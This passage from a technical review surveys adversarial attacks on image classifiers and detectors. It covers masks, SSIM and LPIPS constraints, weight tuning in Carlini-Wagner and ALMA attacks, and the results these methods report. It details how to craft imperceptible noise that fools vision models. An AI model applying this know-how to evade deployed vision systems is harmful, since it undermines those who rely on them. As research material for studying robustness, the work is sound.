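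Real networks depart from these illustrations in several ways. One is that the gradient changes during the attack. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) analysed how the cross-entropy gradient changes as an attack drives an image towards a chosen wrong label. While the network is confident in another label, the gradient is close to the difference between the gradients of those two labels' scores. When the network is uncertain, the gradient becomes a weighted mixture of all the labels' score gradients, and it fades to zero once the network is confident in the chosen label. A single w therefore describes only part of the path well.

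Most attacks do not move in the direction of w either. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. If w = (3, 1) and M treats both pixels alike, noise in FGSM's direction (1, 1) needs 1.25 times the squared distance of noise along w to have the same effect. So even when M treats all pixels alike, scaling FGSM noise loses nothing only if the gradient's entries are equal in size.

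With more than two labels, the path to the target can also pass through a third label. Khabarlak and Koriashkina (2019), in *Minimizing Perceived Image Quality Loss Through Adversarial Attack Scoping*, attacked a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits, a model whose scores are linear in the pixels before they are converted to probabilities. When they pushed an image of a 6 towards 1, the model first called it a 2, and the attack ended with an SSIM of 0.635. A step rule that only raised the score for 1, without also lowering the score for 6, reached the same label with an SSIM of 0.780. Also, visibility is quadratic in the noise only when the noise is faint, and limits on pixel values can rule out the best direction. For example, a budget of 8 forbids the 16 levels in the hedge.

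Zhang and colleagues' experiments come close to testing M⁻¹w on real networks. Their measure penalises differences in noise between neighbouring pixels that are alike in the original picture, so noise can be rough on a hedge but must be smooth on a sky. Smoothing noise under this penalty means multiplying it by an inverse matrix that depends only on the picture. When they smoothed the gradient at each step of a Euclidean version of PGD, the attack got worse. Success against Inception v3 fell from 100% to 96% and the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.80 to 2.10. On handwritten digits the distance nearly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. They attribute this to steps that were only weakly related to the gradient, especially in flat black or white areas. The linear model predicts some of the extra distance, since closing the gap along M⁻¹w takes a larger Euclidean distance than along w.

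Zhang and colleagues got much better results by building the smoothing into Carlini and Wagner's attack than by applying it afterwards, because every candidate was already smooth and the gradient accounted for the smoothing. On Inception v3, the distance fell from 4.91 for the original attack to 3.00, with success unchanged at 99%. They found this surprising, since they had expected the extra constraint to weaken the attack. The original attack may not have been well optimized, because plain PGD, without smoothing, had a smaller distance than either version. Smoothing the finished noise by multiplying it by an inverse matrix is a safe shortcut only when the gradient stays constant.

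### Reshaping finished noise with a mask

Reshaping is a middle option between scaling the noise and building a term into the objective. It multiplies the noise at each pixel by a separate factor, and the grid of factors is called a mask. If M is diagonal and the noise is w, a mask with entries 1/mᵢ turns w into M⁻¹w, so reshaping afterwards would recover everything that plain scaling loses. In the two-pixel example, the mask (1, 1/9) turns (1, 1) into the best direction.

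SSIM compares windows of pixels, though, so its M links neighbouring pixels, and a mask of positive factors can't change the sign of the noise at any pixel. Take two pixels, and let M have 5 on the diagonal and −4 off it, so that moving both pixels in the same direction causes less distortion than moving them in opposite directions, much as with SSIM on a bright patch with little contrast. Let w = (1, −0.5) and the gap be 10. Scaling w gives (8, −4), with a distortion of 656. The best a positive mask can do is remove the second pixel's noise, giving (10, 0) and a distortion of 500. The true optimum is (13.3, 6.7), with a distortion of 400, and it moves the second pixel against its own gradient to keep the patch smooth. The mask achieves part of this reduction, but only an attack that takes account of M while choosing the signs can achieve the rest.

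Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images*, built a mask without any training. For each pixel and colour channel, they took the standard deviation over three neighbouring pixels horizontally and vertically, kept the smaller value, took its square root and normalised the map. Pixel values vary a lot across a straight edge but little along it, so keeping the smaller value protects edges as well as flat areas. They applied the map after every step of the attack. At a fixed strength this lowered the success rate considerably, so they raised the strength until the success rate matched that of the unmasked attack. On ResNet-50 at 70% success, the mask lowered the LPIPS distance of iterative FGSM from 0.0016 to 0.0012 but raised the Euclidean distance from 0.38 to 0.49. As in the two-pixel example, there was more noise in total but less of it where the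 measure is sensitive.

They also tried shrinking the finished noise with an optimiser that reduced its distance from the original, stopping just before the model's answer became correct again. Reducing the Euclidean distance, which is close to plain scaling, lowered LPIPS from 0.0016 to 0.0012. Reducing LPIPS directly lowered it to 0.0003, though the Euclidean distance fell less. The second result is partly due to scoring the attack on the same measure it was minimising, but it shows how much a finished perturbation can improve on a given score without a fresh attack.

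Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, converted finished noise to one brightness channel and two colour channels, weakened the colour channels and faded all three towards the edges of the picture. They then reran the attack at decreasing strength until the reshaped noise stopped working. The Euclidean distance fell by 22% on average over three attacks and three networks, and by between 6% and 41% in individual cases. Keeping some of the colour noise worked better than removing it all. For FGSM on ResNet-50, the distance was 23.95 with a fifth of the colour noise left in and 25.87 with none, because the attack then relied on the brightness channel alone. The fading assumes that the object is in the middle of the photograph, and they report no perceptual score alongside the distances.

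Several attacks trim finished noise piece by piece without a map of how visible it is at each pixel. *Curls & Whey* (2019) halves the noise in groups of equal value, starting with the largest, then sets the noise to zero at about 1% of the pixels, chosen at random. It undoes any change that makes the model right again. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs a separate binary search on each altered value, one at a time, and Foolbox includes a similar attack. The total amount that can be trimmed before the attack fails is limited, and the pixels trimmed first can use up most of it. The order therefore determines where the noise remains, and a visibility map would be a sensible way to choose it.

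### A trained mask

*Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2022) uses such a map in a two-stage attack. The first stage generates ordinary PGD noise. In the second, a network built on ResNet-18 predicts a mask the size of the image, and the attack multiplies the noise by this mask. The network's training loss is the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong label minus λ times the SSIM between the altered image and the original, with λ = 0.001. The network thus learns to reduce noise where SSIM is sensitive to it while keeping the attack effective.

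The next stage divides the picture into 3,136 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and sorts them by sensitivity, using a map taken from the SSIM calculation. A binary search, which takes at most 12 runs of the model, then finds how many of the most sensitive blocks can lose all their noise before the model's answer becomes correct. Like the search for a multiplier, this search assumes that the answer changes only once along the way.

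The target in the main test was an adversarially trained ResNet-34, and the test images were 100 from each of 20 mini-ImageNet classes.

| Budget (0 to 1 scale) | SSIM, PGD | SSIM, reshaped | Success, PGD | Success, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 75% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 97% | 97% |

Reshaping the noise works better here than lowering PGD's budget. PGD at a budget of 0.03 has an SSIM of 0.88 and a 75% success rate, while the reshaped noise at 0.10 has an SSIM of 0.93 and a 97% success rate.

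The trained mask accounts for less of this gain than its place in the design suggests. At a budget of 0.05, the mask alone raised SSIM from 0.78 to 0.82. It also accounts for the two-point drop in attack success, since the block search never accepts an image that the model classifies correctly. Deleting blocks in random order raised SSIM from 0.82 to 0.89, and sorting them by sensitivity raised it to 0.94. The largest single gain, 0.07 of the 0.16, therefore came from removing surplus noise in no particular order. Searching for a noise multiplier for each image would also have removed surplus noise, but He and colleagues do not compare against this method. How much of the gain comes from better placement of the noise is therefore uncertain, though the 0.05 from sorting is good evidence that some of it does.

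The weight λ had little effect over a wide range. With the mask alone, at the same budget, increasing λ from 0.001 to 0.5 raised SSIM from 0.82 to 0.84. At λ = 1, SSIM reached 0.88 and the success rate fell from 89% to 86%.

### Scoping

Khabarlak and Koriashkina restrict the attack to part of the image, which they call scoping. They choose the pixels by the model's sensitivity, without considering the viewer's. In a logistic regression, each pixel has one weight per digit, so the difference between the weights for the target digit and the true digit shows how much changing that pixel helps the attack. The attack changes a pixel only if the absolute difference exceeds a threshold. In one example, making the model classify a 7 as a 2 with the threshold at zero gave an SSIM of 0.931. With a threshold of 0.65 and larger steps, the attack succeeded by changing only three pixels, with an SSIM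 of 0.926.

Over all pairs of digits, scoping with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an average SSIM of 0.76, worse than the 0.83 of an iterative gradient attack without scoping. Choosing the best threshold between 0 and 1 raised the average to 0.87. The advantage therefore came from trying several thresholds and keeping the best, and the unscoped attack got no such selection. A high threshold can also leave too few pixels for any attack to succeed. *SmoothFool* (2019) similarly found that the more strongly it smoothed the noise, the less often the attack worked.

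SSIM may understate how visible the scoped attack is. Its penalty levels off in flat windows, so a few drastic changes in a few windows of black background can lower SSIM less than faint noise in all of them. Khabarlak and Koriashkina conclude that people would also mind a strong change to several pixels less than a slight change to all of them, but they measured this with SSIM and tested no viewers. Zhang and colleagues, however, call the extreme case, an attack that changes a single pixel, arguably one of the most visible attacks.

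## How is a similarity measure put into the objective, and how is its weight set?

An attacker who scales the noise afterwards fools the model and hides the noise in separate steps, and so never has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. An attack that optimizes for both at once needs a weight to set that trade-off. Much of the work on built-in similarity terms has been about how to choose this weight or avoid needing one.

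### A weighted sum

The simplest objective is the sum D + c·f from the first section, where D can be 1 − SSIM or any other distance. The weight c multiplies the fooling term, so raising it makes the similarity term count for less. Carlini and Wagner require that f be zero or below exactly when the model gives the label t that the attacker wants. They compared seven candidates, and the one they found most effective uses the logits Z, the network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities:

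$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;0\Big)$$

This is the lead of the strongest other label over t, and it is zero once t is ahead.

An example with a single number shows what c does. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer once δ reaches 1, and the attacker minimises

$$\delta^2+c\cdot\max(0,\,1-\delta)$$

Below δ = 1, the slope of this sum is 2δ − c, so if c is less than 2, the sum falls until δ = c/2. The minimum is at 0.5 with c = 1 and at 0.95 with c = 1.9, and the attack fails in both cases. From c = 2 on, the minimum is at δ = 1, because past that point the fooling term is zero and δ² only rises. A perfect optimiser would therefore find the same minimum even with a weight of a million.

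This depends on the shape of f. Without the floor at zero, the fooling term would be c(1 − δ) and the minimum would always be at c/2, so c = 10 would give five times more noise than necessary. If the attacker squared the shortfall instead, the minimum would be at c/(1 + c), which is 0.99 for c = 99 and never reaches 1. Carlini and Wagner also allow a floor of −κ, where κ is a confidence margin, and in the example a large weight then takes δ to 1 + κ. The extra noise makes the wrong answer win by a larger margin, which helps the attack transfer to another model.

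A large weight does cause problems for real optimisers. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but the noise grew. They attribute the larger noise to the early steps, which follow f and all but ignore D when c is large. In the example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and c = 100 jumps from 0 to 10 on its first step. The example has only one dimension, so the optimiser can only return along the same line, but an image that overshoots may return to a part of the boundary further from the original.

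They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the noise at that weight was within 5% of the best they found at any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success, for 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. It is like the search for a noise multiplier in the previous section, except that each test is a whole attack instead of one forward run. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, describes a version that stops if c passes a preset upper bound.

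### Why one weight does not fit all images

The threshold of 2 in the example is a case of a more general rule. In the linear model of the previous section, a perturbation closes wᵀδ of a gap b and has a visibility of δᵀMδ. Minimising δᵀMδ + c·max(0, b − wᵀδ) gives δ = (c/2)M⁻¹w for as long as the gap is open, and the gap closes when c reaches

$$c^*=\frac{2b}{w^\top M^{-1}w}=\frac{2D^*}{b}$$

Here D* is the visibility of the least visible perturbation that fools the model. In the two-pixel case with M = diag(1, 9), D* is 90 and the gap is 10, so c* is 18. The attacker cannot work out c* in advance, because it depends on D*, which the attacker is still trying to find.

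The formula also shows why the weight varies so widely. With the squared Euclidean norm as the distance, an image that lies 0.05 from the nearest wrong answer, with a gap of 10 between the scores, needs a weight of 0.0005. An image that lies 4 away, with a gap of 1, needs a weight of 32. These images are invented, but the range is realistic. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best weights that Carlini and Wagner's search found on MNIST, which ran from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often needed higher weights, which fits the formula, since such training is meant to push the nearest wrong answer further away.

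The weight also depends on the distance measure and the scale of the logits. If the least visible change that fools the model has a squared Euclidean norm of 1 and the gap is 10, c* is 0.2. If the measure is 1 − SSIM and the least visible change lowers SSIM by 0.001, c* is 0.0002 for the same gap. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes none of the model's answers, but it makes the gap ten times as large and cuts c* to a tenth.

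Some losses need different weights at different points in the same attack. When f uses the target label's probability, its gradient is tiny at the start because that probability is close to zero. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end. For one loss of this kind, the average weight they needed was 10⁶. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the original and the adversarial example, so a single weight can work throughout the attack. With target labels chosen at random on MNIST, the logit version of f above succeeded every time. The same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range.

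### A hard limit on the measure

An attacker can avoid choosing the weight c by fixing a similarity limit in advance and maximising the loss within it, as PGD does with a pixel budget. Pochimireddy and colleagues start from the limit SSIM ≥ 1 − ε², which means the same on every image, whatever the size of the model's scores.

The difficulty is the projection. With an L∞ budget it only has to clip each pixel, and with a Euclidean budget it multiplies the noise by one factor. For SSIM, a single window whose average brightness stays the same is almost as easy. Write u for the original window's deviations from its mean, v for the altered window's deviations, n for the number of pixels and η for 1/(1 − ε²). The limit then becomes

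$$\|v-\eta u\|^2\le(\eta^2-1)\|u\|^2+\eta\,\varepsilon^2 nC_2$$

The allowed windows form a ball centred on a slightly higher-contrast version of the original. (Pochimireddy and colleagues print the radius without the −1, which would allow a large change even at ε = 0.) For the four-pixel patch (100, 120, 140, 160) and a limit of SSIM ≥ 0.95, the centre is about (98.4, 119.5, 140.5, 161.6) and the radius is 15.1. The half-strength zigzag from the table of scores is 11.3 from the centre, so it is inside the ball. The full zigzag is 21.2 away, so projection would move it straight towards the centre.

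A whole image has no such formula. With 11 × 11 windows, a pixel away from the edges belongs to 121 of them, so changing it to repair one window alters 120 others. The limit applies to the average over all windows, so it doesn't determine which ones to repair. The allowed set is also not convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed images can leave it. For example, if an image has two flat windows, adding noise of 16 levels to either one alone gives a total penalty of 0.81. The image halfway between those two noisy images has 8 levels of noise in both windows and a total penalty of 1.04, so a limit of 0.9 allows the two noisy images but not the one halfway between them.

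Pochimireddy and colleagues get round this by simplifying the problem. They put separate limits on S₁ and S₂, the brightness and pattern factors, and replace the model's loss with a straight-line approximation. For one MNIST digit, the multiplier on the pattern limit was about 145 times the one on the brightness limit. (A multiplier here measures how much the loss would gain if its limit were relaxed slightly.) They therefore drop the brightness allowance and require the mean to stay the same. A standard solver can handle what remains, but it was too slow for ImageNet and sometimes stopped short of an accurate answer. So they derived a faster approximation:

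$$x'=\mu+\eta u+r\,\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|}$$

Here r is the radius of the ball. The formula uses one mean for the whole image, so it treats the image as a single window. It therefore loses most of SSIM's sensitivity to where a change occurs, as a correlation over the whole image also does. The noise points along the plain gradient, and the formula adjusts only the noise's length to suit the image's overall contrast.

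Their attack repeats the step until the model is wrong, measuring similarity from the latest image each time instead of the original, so the limit holds for each step but not for the whole attack. Since √(1−S₂) obeys the triangle inequality and the exact version keeps the mean fixed, k steps can move the image at most kε from the original. Ten steps at ε = 0.005, a setting they used on ImageNet, would still guarantee a single-window SSIM of at least 0.9975.

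LPIPS is harder, because a neural network defines the limit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* gives an attack modelled on PGD. Let φ(x) be the vector of network features that LPIPS compares, and J_φ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. For a small step δ, the LPIPS distance is about ‖J_φδ‖, so the best step of a given LPIPS length points along (J_φᵀJ_φ)⁻¹∇J. This is the M⁻¹w of the previous section, with M = J_φᵀJ_φ, which changes at every step. For a 224 × 224 colour image, M would have over 22 billion entries, so the attack never computes M in full. It approximates the step direction with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of M with a vector.

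The attack then has to project the image back within the LPIPS limit, and the paper tests two ways to approximate this. Newton's method uses the gradient of LPIPS to estimate how far to move, and usually needs two or three iterations. The other method bisects along the straight line back to the original image, which amounts to scaling the noise down inside the attack. Newton's method made a much stronger attack at the same limit when AlexNet measured LPIPS. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes to 28.7%, compared with 45.2% for bisection. Bisection was stronger when the attacked network also supplied the LPIPS features, with accuracy at 43.3%, compared with 49.7% for Newton's method.

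The paper's second attack replaces the limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\max_{x'}\;J(x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\text{LPIPS}(x',x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The weight λ multiplies the similarity term, so raising it makes the noise fainter, the opposite of raising c. It starts at 0.01, and the attack multiplies it by 10 whenever a round of gradient steps ends outside the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside, a projection brings it back within the limit. A faster version, meant for adversarial training, raises λ from 1 to 10 over a single run and skips the final projection. Its results can exceed the limit, so the paper does not use it to evaluate models.

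With the Euclidean norm, an attack can avoid both the weight and a fixed limit. The 2018 attack by Rony and colleagues keeps the noisy image on a sphere around the original, shrinking the sphere slightly if the image fools the model and enlarging it slightly if not. Each iteration takes one gradient step and then rescales the noise to the new radius. The attack needs no weight because the step's direction comes from the fooling loss alone. Rescaling works because the sphere is so simple, and an SSIM version would need the awkward projection described above.

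### Multipliers that change with the noise

A weight can also adjust itself during the attack. In the one-number example, the attacker can write the problem with a multiplier μ in place of c:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\;\delta^2+\mu(1-\delta)$$

At each iteration, δ takes a step that lowers this expression and μ takes a step that raises it. The slope with respect to μ is 1 − δ, the remaining shortfall, so μ grows while the attack is failing and shrinks once δ has passed 1. They settle at δ = 1 and μ = 2, the threshold weight from before. If μ moves ten times as fast as δ, both swing back and forth around these values before settling. Methods that update the noise and the multiplier together are called primal-dual, and Dai and colleagues use one to regularise existing attacks.

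Hameed and György keep Carlini and Wagner's fooling loss and add four constraints based on SSIM, each with its own multiplier. Two set minimum values for S₁ and S₂, the two factors of SSIM. The other two keep the image in the region where those minimums define convex sets, which in practice means that the pattern in a window can reverse only slightly. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the noise, clips the pixels to valid values and adjusts the multipliers, which cannot go below zero. All four multipliers start at zero, so the similarity term is absent at first and grows when SSIM falls below its minimum.

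Hameed and György still use binary search to set c, the scale of the fooling loss, with nine rounds of 1,000 steps. This is probably because the multipliers take time to adjust, and until they do, c determines how far the fooling loss can move the image. Hameed and György also note that the method is not guaranteed to find the best solution, because the problem is not convex.

The augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation method, combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. In the example it adds (ρ/2)(1 − δ)², which moves the minimum to δ = (μ + ρ)/(2 + ρ). With μ = 0, ρ = 2 gives δ = 0.5, and even ρ = 198 gives only 0.99. If ρ stays at 2 and μ increases by ρ(1 − δ) after each round, the noise still approaches the boundary: μ takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and δ takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94.

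*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attack might combine multipliers with squared penalties. The multipliers let the solution meet its constraints without penalty weights that grow towards infinity, and the squared terms guide the search while the multipliers are still poor estimates. The paper attacks models that work on loan applications and network traffic, where an altered record has to keep relations such as the debt-to-income ratio plausible, and it gives each constraint its own multiplier and penalty. An image attack could treat limits on SSIM, colour and pixel change in the same way.

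### ALMA, step by step

In 2020, Rony and colleagues applied the augmented Lagrangian method to minimum-distance attacks with ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks). ALMA minimises a distance D, which can be 1 − SSIM, subject to the model misclassifying the input. The textbook algorithm was not competitive on this problem, and most of ALMA's design consists of fixes to it.

Its constraint is a ratio of logits. Sort the logits from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, and let z_y be the correct label's:

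$$r=\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct label's logit is 8 and the next two are 5 and 2, r is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5. It is negative only when the model is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the raw difference from 3 to 300 but leaves r at 0.5, so using r removes one reason the right weight differs between models.

The penalty function turns r into a cost that the attack adds to D:

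$$P(r)=\begin{cases}\mu r+\mu\rho r^2+\tfrac16\rho^2r^3 & r\ge0\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu r}{1-\rho r} & r<0\end{cases}$$

The penalty function's slope is μ at r = 0. It increases with r while the model is right and shrinks once the model is wrong, so the pull towards a wrong answer fades after the attack succeeds. The multiplier is then updated to the slope at the current r. With μ = ρ = 1, ALMA's starting values, the multiplier rises to 2.125 at r = 0.5 and falls to 0.44 at r = −0.5. A common alternative, called PHR, would raise it only to 1.5 at r = 0.5. Rony and colleagues preferred the steeper function because a multiplier that grows slowly leaves the attack without an adversarial example for longer. ALMA responds to that by raising ρ, which tends to make the final noise larger.

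The textbook method minimises D + P almost completely before each update of the multiplier μ. A few hundred iterations are too few for that, and the attack would also need a rule for when to stop each round. ALMA instead updates μ at every iteration, which makes it unstable. If r stayed at 0.5 with ρ = 1, μ would roughly double each time and pass 1,000 within ten iterations. The fooling term would then dominate, and the noise would grow sharply.

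The remedy is a moving average, in which the next multiplier is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the new value. The value of α is 0.9 for runs of 1,000 iterations and 0.5 for runs of 100. In the same ten iterations, α = 0.9 would take the multiplier only to about 2.8. When Rony and colleagues attacked one MNIST digit, the final Euclidean norm was 2.13 without the average and 1.71 with it. This is a single image, but their plot of the run shows why the norms differ. Without the average, the multiplier spikes repeatedly and the size of the noise jumps with it.

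The penalty parameter ρ changes much less often. Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has not yet found an adversarial example and r has fallen by less than 5% since the last check. Textbook versions use factors between 2 and 100 but update far less often.

The size of the first step accounts for the units of the distance. A step that suits a Euclidean norm around 1 would be far too large for 1 − SSIM, which may be a few ten-thousandths at the end of an attack. ALMA therefore sizes the step by the rise in D that it causes. The preset rise is 0.5 for the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), 0.1 for the Euclidean norm and 0.05 for CIEDE2000. A tenth of the expected final distance usually works, so the attacker needs a rough estimate of that distance for each measure, but not for each image. The rise for SSIM is much smaller. In a textured window with a standard deviation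 of 40, it corresponds to noise of about 0.3 levels, which is finer than an 8-bit file can record.

Later steps use RMSProp, which divides each pixel's gradient by a running average of its recent size. That average usually starts at zero, so the first division is by a very small number, which makes the first step very large. ALMA starts it at 1 to preserve the step length it has just calculated.

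ALMA keeps the learning rate, which scales every step, constant until it finds its first adversarial example, because the image may still need to move far. The rate then decays exponentially, reaching a hundredth of its initial value by the last iteration. The smaller steps let the image settle close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. The image still crosses that boundary from time to time, so ALMA returns the adversarial example from the whole run that is closest to the original image.

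## What have attacks using SSIM or correlation achieved?

The results depend a good deal on how much the similarity measure shapes the noise. In ALMA and a few other attacks, the measure's gradient affects every pixel at every step. Other attacks use SSIM only to decide how to mix noise from older attacks, and most attacks that use correlation check its value without using its gradient.

### SSIM limits against adversarially trained models

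Hameed and György tested their SSIM attack on adversarially trained models because older attacks already fool ordinary models with hardly any visible noise. They mainly compared it with the elastic-net attack, which combines Carlini and Wagner's fooling loss with a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the noise and a more lightly weighted one on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They ran the SSIM attack starting from zero noise and also from the elastic-net attack's final noise.

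Their MNIST model had trained on PGD noise of up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and PGD with the same budget fooled it on only 7% of test images. The elastic-net attack and both SSIM attacks fooled it on all or nearly all of them. This gap is little evidence of SSIM's effect, because none of these three attacks had a pixel budget, and an attacker without one can always turn the picture into a different digit. A better comparison counts only successes above a minimum SSIM. With minimums up to 0.8, the three attacks did equally well, with success rates over 80%. Above 0.8, the elastic-net attack did somewhat better than the SSIM attack that started from zero, and the SSIM attack that started from elastic-net noise did best.

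SSIM helped mainly with the worst images. The elastic-net attack made some digits unreadable, while neither SSIM attack produced an image with an SSIM below 0.5. For one handwritten 3, the elastic-net image had a Euclidean distance of 2.69 from the original and an SSIM of 0.39, and a person could barely recognise the digit. Starting from that noise, an SSIM attack reached an SSIM of 0.58 at a distance of 2.67, and the 3 was easy to read again. In both images, at least one pixel changed by almost the full range from black to white. The SSIM constraint kept the digit's shape, but the change was still easy to see.

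The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, where Hameed and György attacked three defended networks with 1,000 images. Both SSIM attacks fooled all three networks on every image, while the elastic-net attack failed on some images for two of them. The gap was widest on the network that resisted PGD best. There, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's with a minimum SSIM of 0.8, and 20 points higher with a minimum of 0.9. They describe the second gap as almost 30% in relative terms, which implies success rates of roughly 90% and 70%. On the same network, 4.5% of the elastic-net attack's successes had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% of the SSIM attack's.

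Only one of the two attacks optimises SSIM, so it could be expected to do somewhat better on that measure. The results are better evidence that a high PGD success rate can include images that have changed class for people too. Raising the PGD budget from 8 to 20 levels cut one defended network's accuracy from 46% to 14%, but at 20 levels some photographs of aeroplanes and deer looked to people like a frog, a dog or a bird.

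### An SSIM limit that mostly sets the length of the step

The fast attack formula that Pochimireddy and colleagues derived uses the original's mean where the altered image's mean should stand, so it no longer holds the average brightness fixed. The squared distance from the centre of the allowed ball then becomes

$$\|v-\eta u\|^2+n(\mu'-\mu)^2$$

where μ and μ′ are the two images' means and the other symbols are those of the previous section. Any shift in brightness therefore uses up part of the allowance and leaves less for changes to the pattern. The fast version can drift in brightness, but it never breaks the limit on S₂, the pattern factor of SSIM.

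They compared the fast version with four attacks that use pixel norms, each set to give about the same average SSIM. The table shows how often each attack changed the model's answer. The ImageNet model was MobileNetV2, a small network with no special defence.

| Attack | MNIST, SSIM about 0.85 | CIFAR-10, SSIM about 0.998 | ImageNet, SSIM about 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.6% | 58.9% | 82.7% |
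| One Euclidean gradient step | 30.0% | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| PGD, L∞ budget | 6.6% | 76.1% | 92.3% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget | 18.9% | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| Fast SSIM attack | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The fast attack also performed much better when the attacks were compared at the same average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard score based on the mean squared error. On ImageNet, that average was about 65 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 levels per pixel value. An 8-bit file cannot record changes that small, so rounding the attacked images would remove most of the noise.

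The attacks also differ in where they put their noise. On MNIST, the fast attack put it in and around the digit, while the other attacks spread theirs over the black background. For ImageNet, Pochimireddy and colleagues used GradCAM++, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's decision. They set every attack to fool the model on nearly all images and counted the pixels where local SSIM had dropped by more than 0.11. The fast attack disturbed 4.5% of pixels, PGD with an L∞ budget 32% and FGSM 98%. Of the pixels that the fast attack disturbed, 36% lay in the highlighted regions. For FGSM the share was 16%, which is roughly what placing noise without regard to the regions would give, since FGSM disturbed almost the whole image.

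They credit the SSIM constraint for this, and call it intriguing that such a small change to the formula makes such a difference. But the noise in this formula points along the plain gradient, and the SSIM limit does little except set its length. With the corrected radius and their ImageNet setting of ε = 0.005, the gradient step is about 0.7% as long as the vector of the image's deviations from its mean. The stretch in contrast adds only about 0.35% of the step's size.

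A likelier cause is that the fast attack takes small steps and stops as soon as the model is wrong. The other attacks had one budget for all images, large enough to fool the model on the hardest ones. It was 0.5 for FGSM, half the pixel range, and 0.03 for PGD, about 8 pixel levels. If they used the whole budget on every image, they disturbed the easy images far more than necessary. PGD also did worse than a single Euclidean step on MNIST, which suggests its settings were poor.

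Pochimireddy and colleagues partly address this in a smaller test, where they searched for the smallest budget at which each iterative attack worked on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The SSIM attacks still kept their noise closest to the digit and reached higher SSIM in fewer iterations. But Euclidean PGD's noise also gathered around the digit as iterations rose from 10 to 70, as one would expect if small steps account for much of the effect.

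### Making objects vanish

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. *Towards a SSIM based Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Approach for Object Detection* (2024) describes an attack that tries to make Faster R-CNN miss objects altogether. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the picture and then labels them. Each iteration of the attack computes a vanishing loss, which pushes the detector to miss objects, and the SSIM between the altered picture and the original. The attack backpropagates both, so each step has a part that hides objects and a part that raises SSIM.

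The attack reduced three distance scores compared with PGD, RPAttack and two versions of DPAttack. The reductions were more than 29% on a score called LPAD, 1.6% on total variation distance and 27.2% on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The attack's objective used SSIM, which is not one of these scores, so the attack was not simply being measured on what it optimized. PGD is the more useful comparison because RPAttack and DPAttack hide objects by placing small patches on the picture, which are likely to be visible. Even the comparison with PGD is hard to interpret without knowing whether both attacks hid the same number of objects.

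### SSIM as a guide for mixing older attacks

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use SSIM to combine existing attacks instead of designing a new one. DASH works in stages. In each stage, ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, all start from the current image. DASH then takes a weighted average of their ten results and the unchanged image, and passes the average on to the next stage. The attacker learns the weights by minimising

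$$1.3\,p_y(x')+\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

where p_y is the model's confidence in the correct label. After 100 rounds of training on sample images, the weights stay fixed for new ones.

The SSIM gradient therefore reaches only the weights. There are 33 weights, eleven for each of three stages, and they are the same for every picture. They therefore cannot move noise from the sky to the hedge in a particular photograph, as an SSIM term built into the attack's objective can. Averaging does weaken changes on which the attacks disagree. If three attacks with equal weights change a pixel by 7, 7 and −7 levels, the average change is 2.3.

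The weight on the unchanged image scales down the noise. If it is 0.3, the stage adds only 70% of the noise the ten attacks would otherwise contribute. When Nafi and colleagues tried different sets of attacks on one CIFAR-100 model, the three sets that included the unchanged image had SSIM values between 0.933 and 0.944, while the two without it had values of 0.908 and 0.924. The sets differed in other ways too, but these results are consistent with DASH partly learning how much to scale down the noise.

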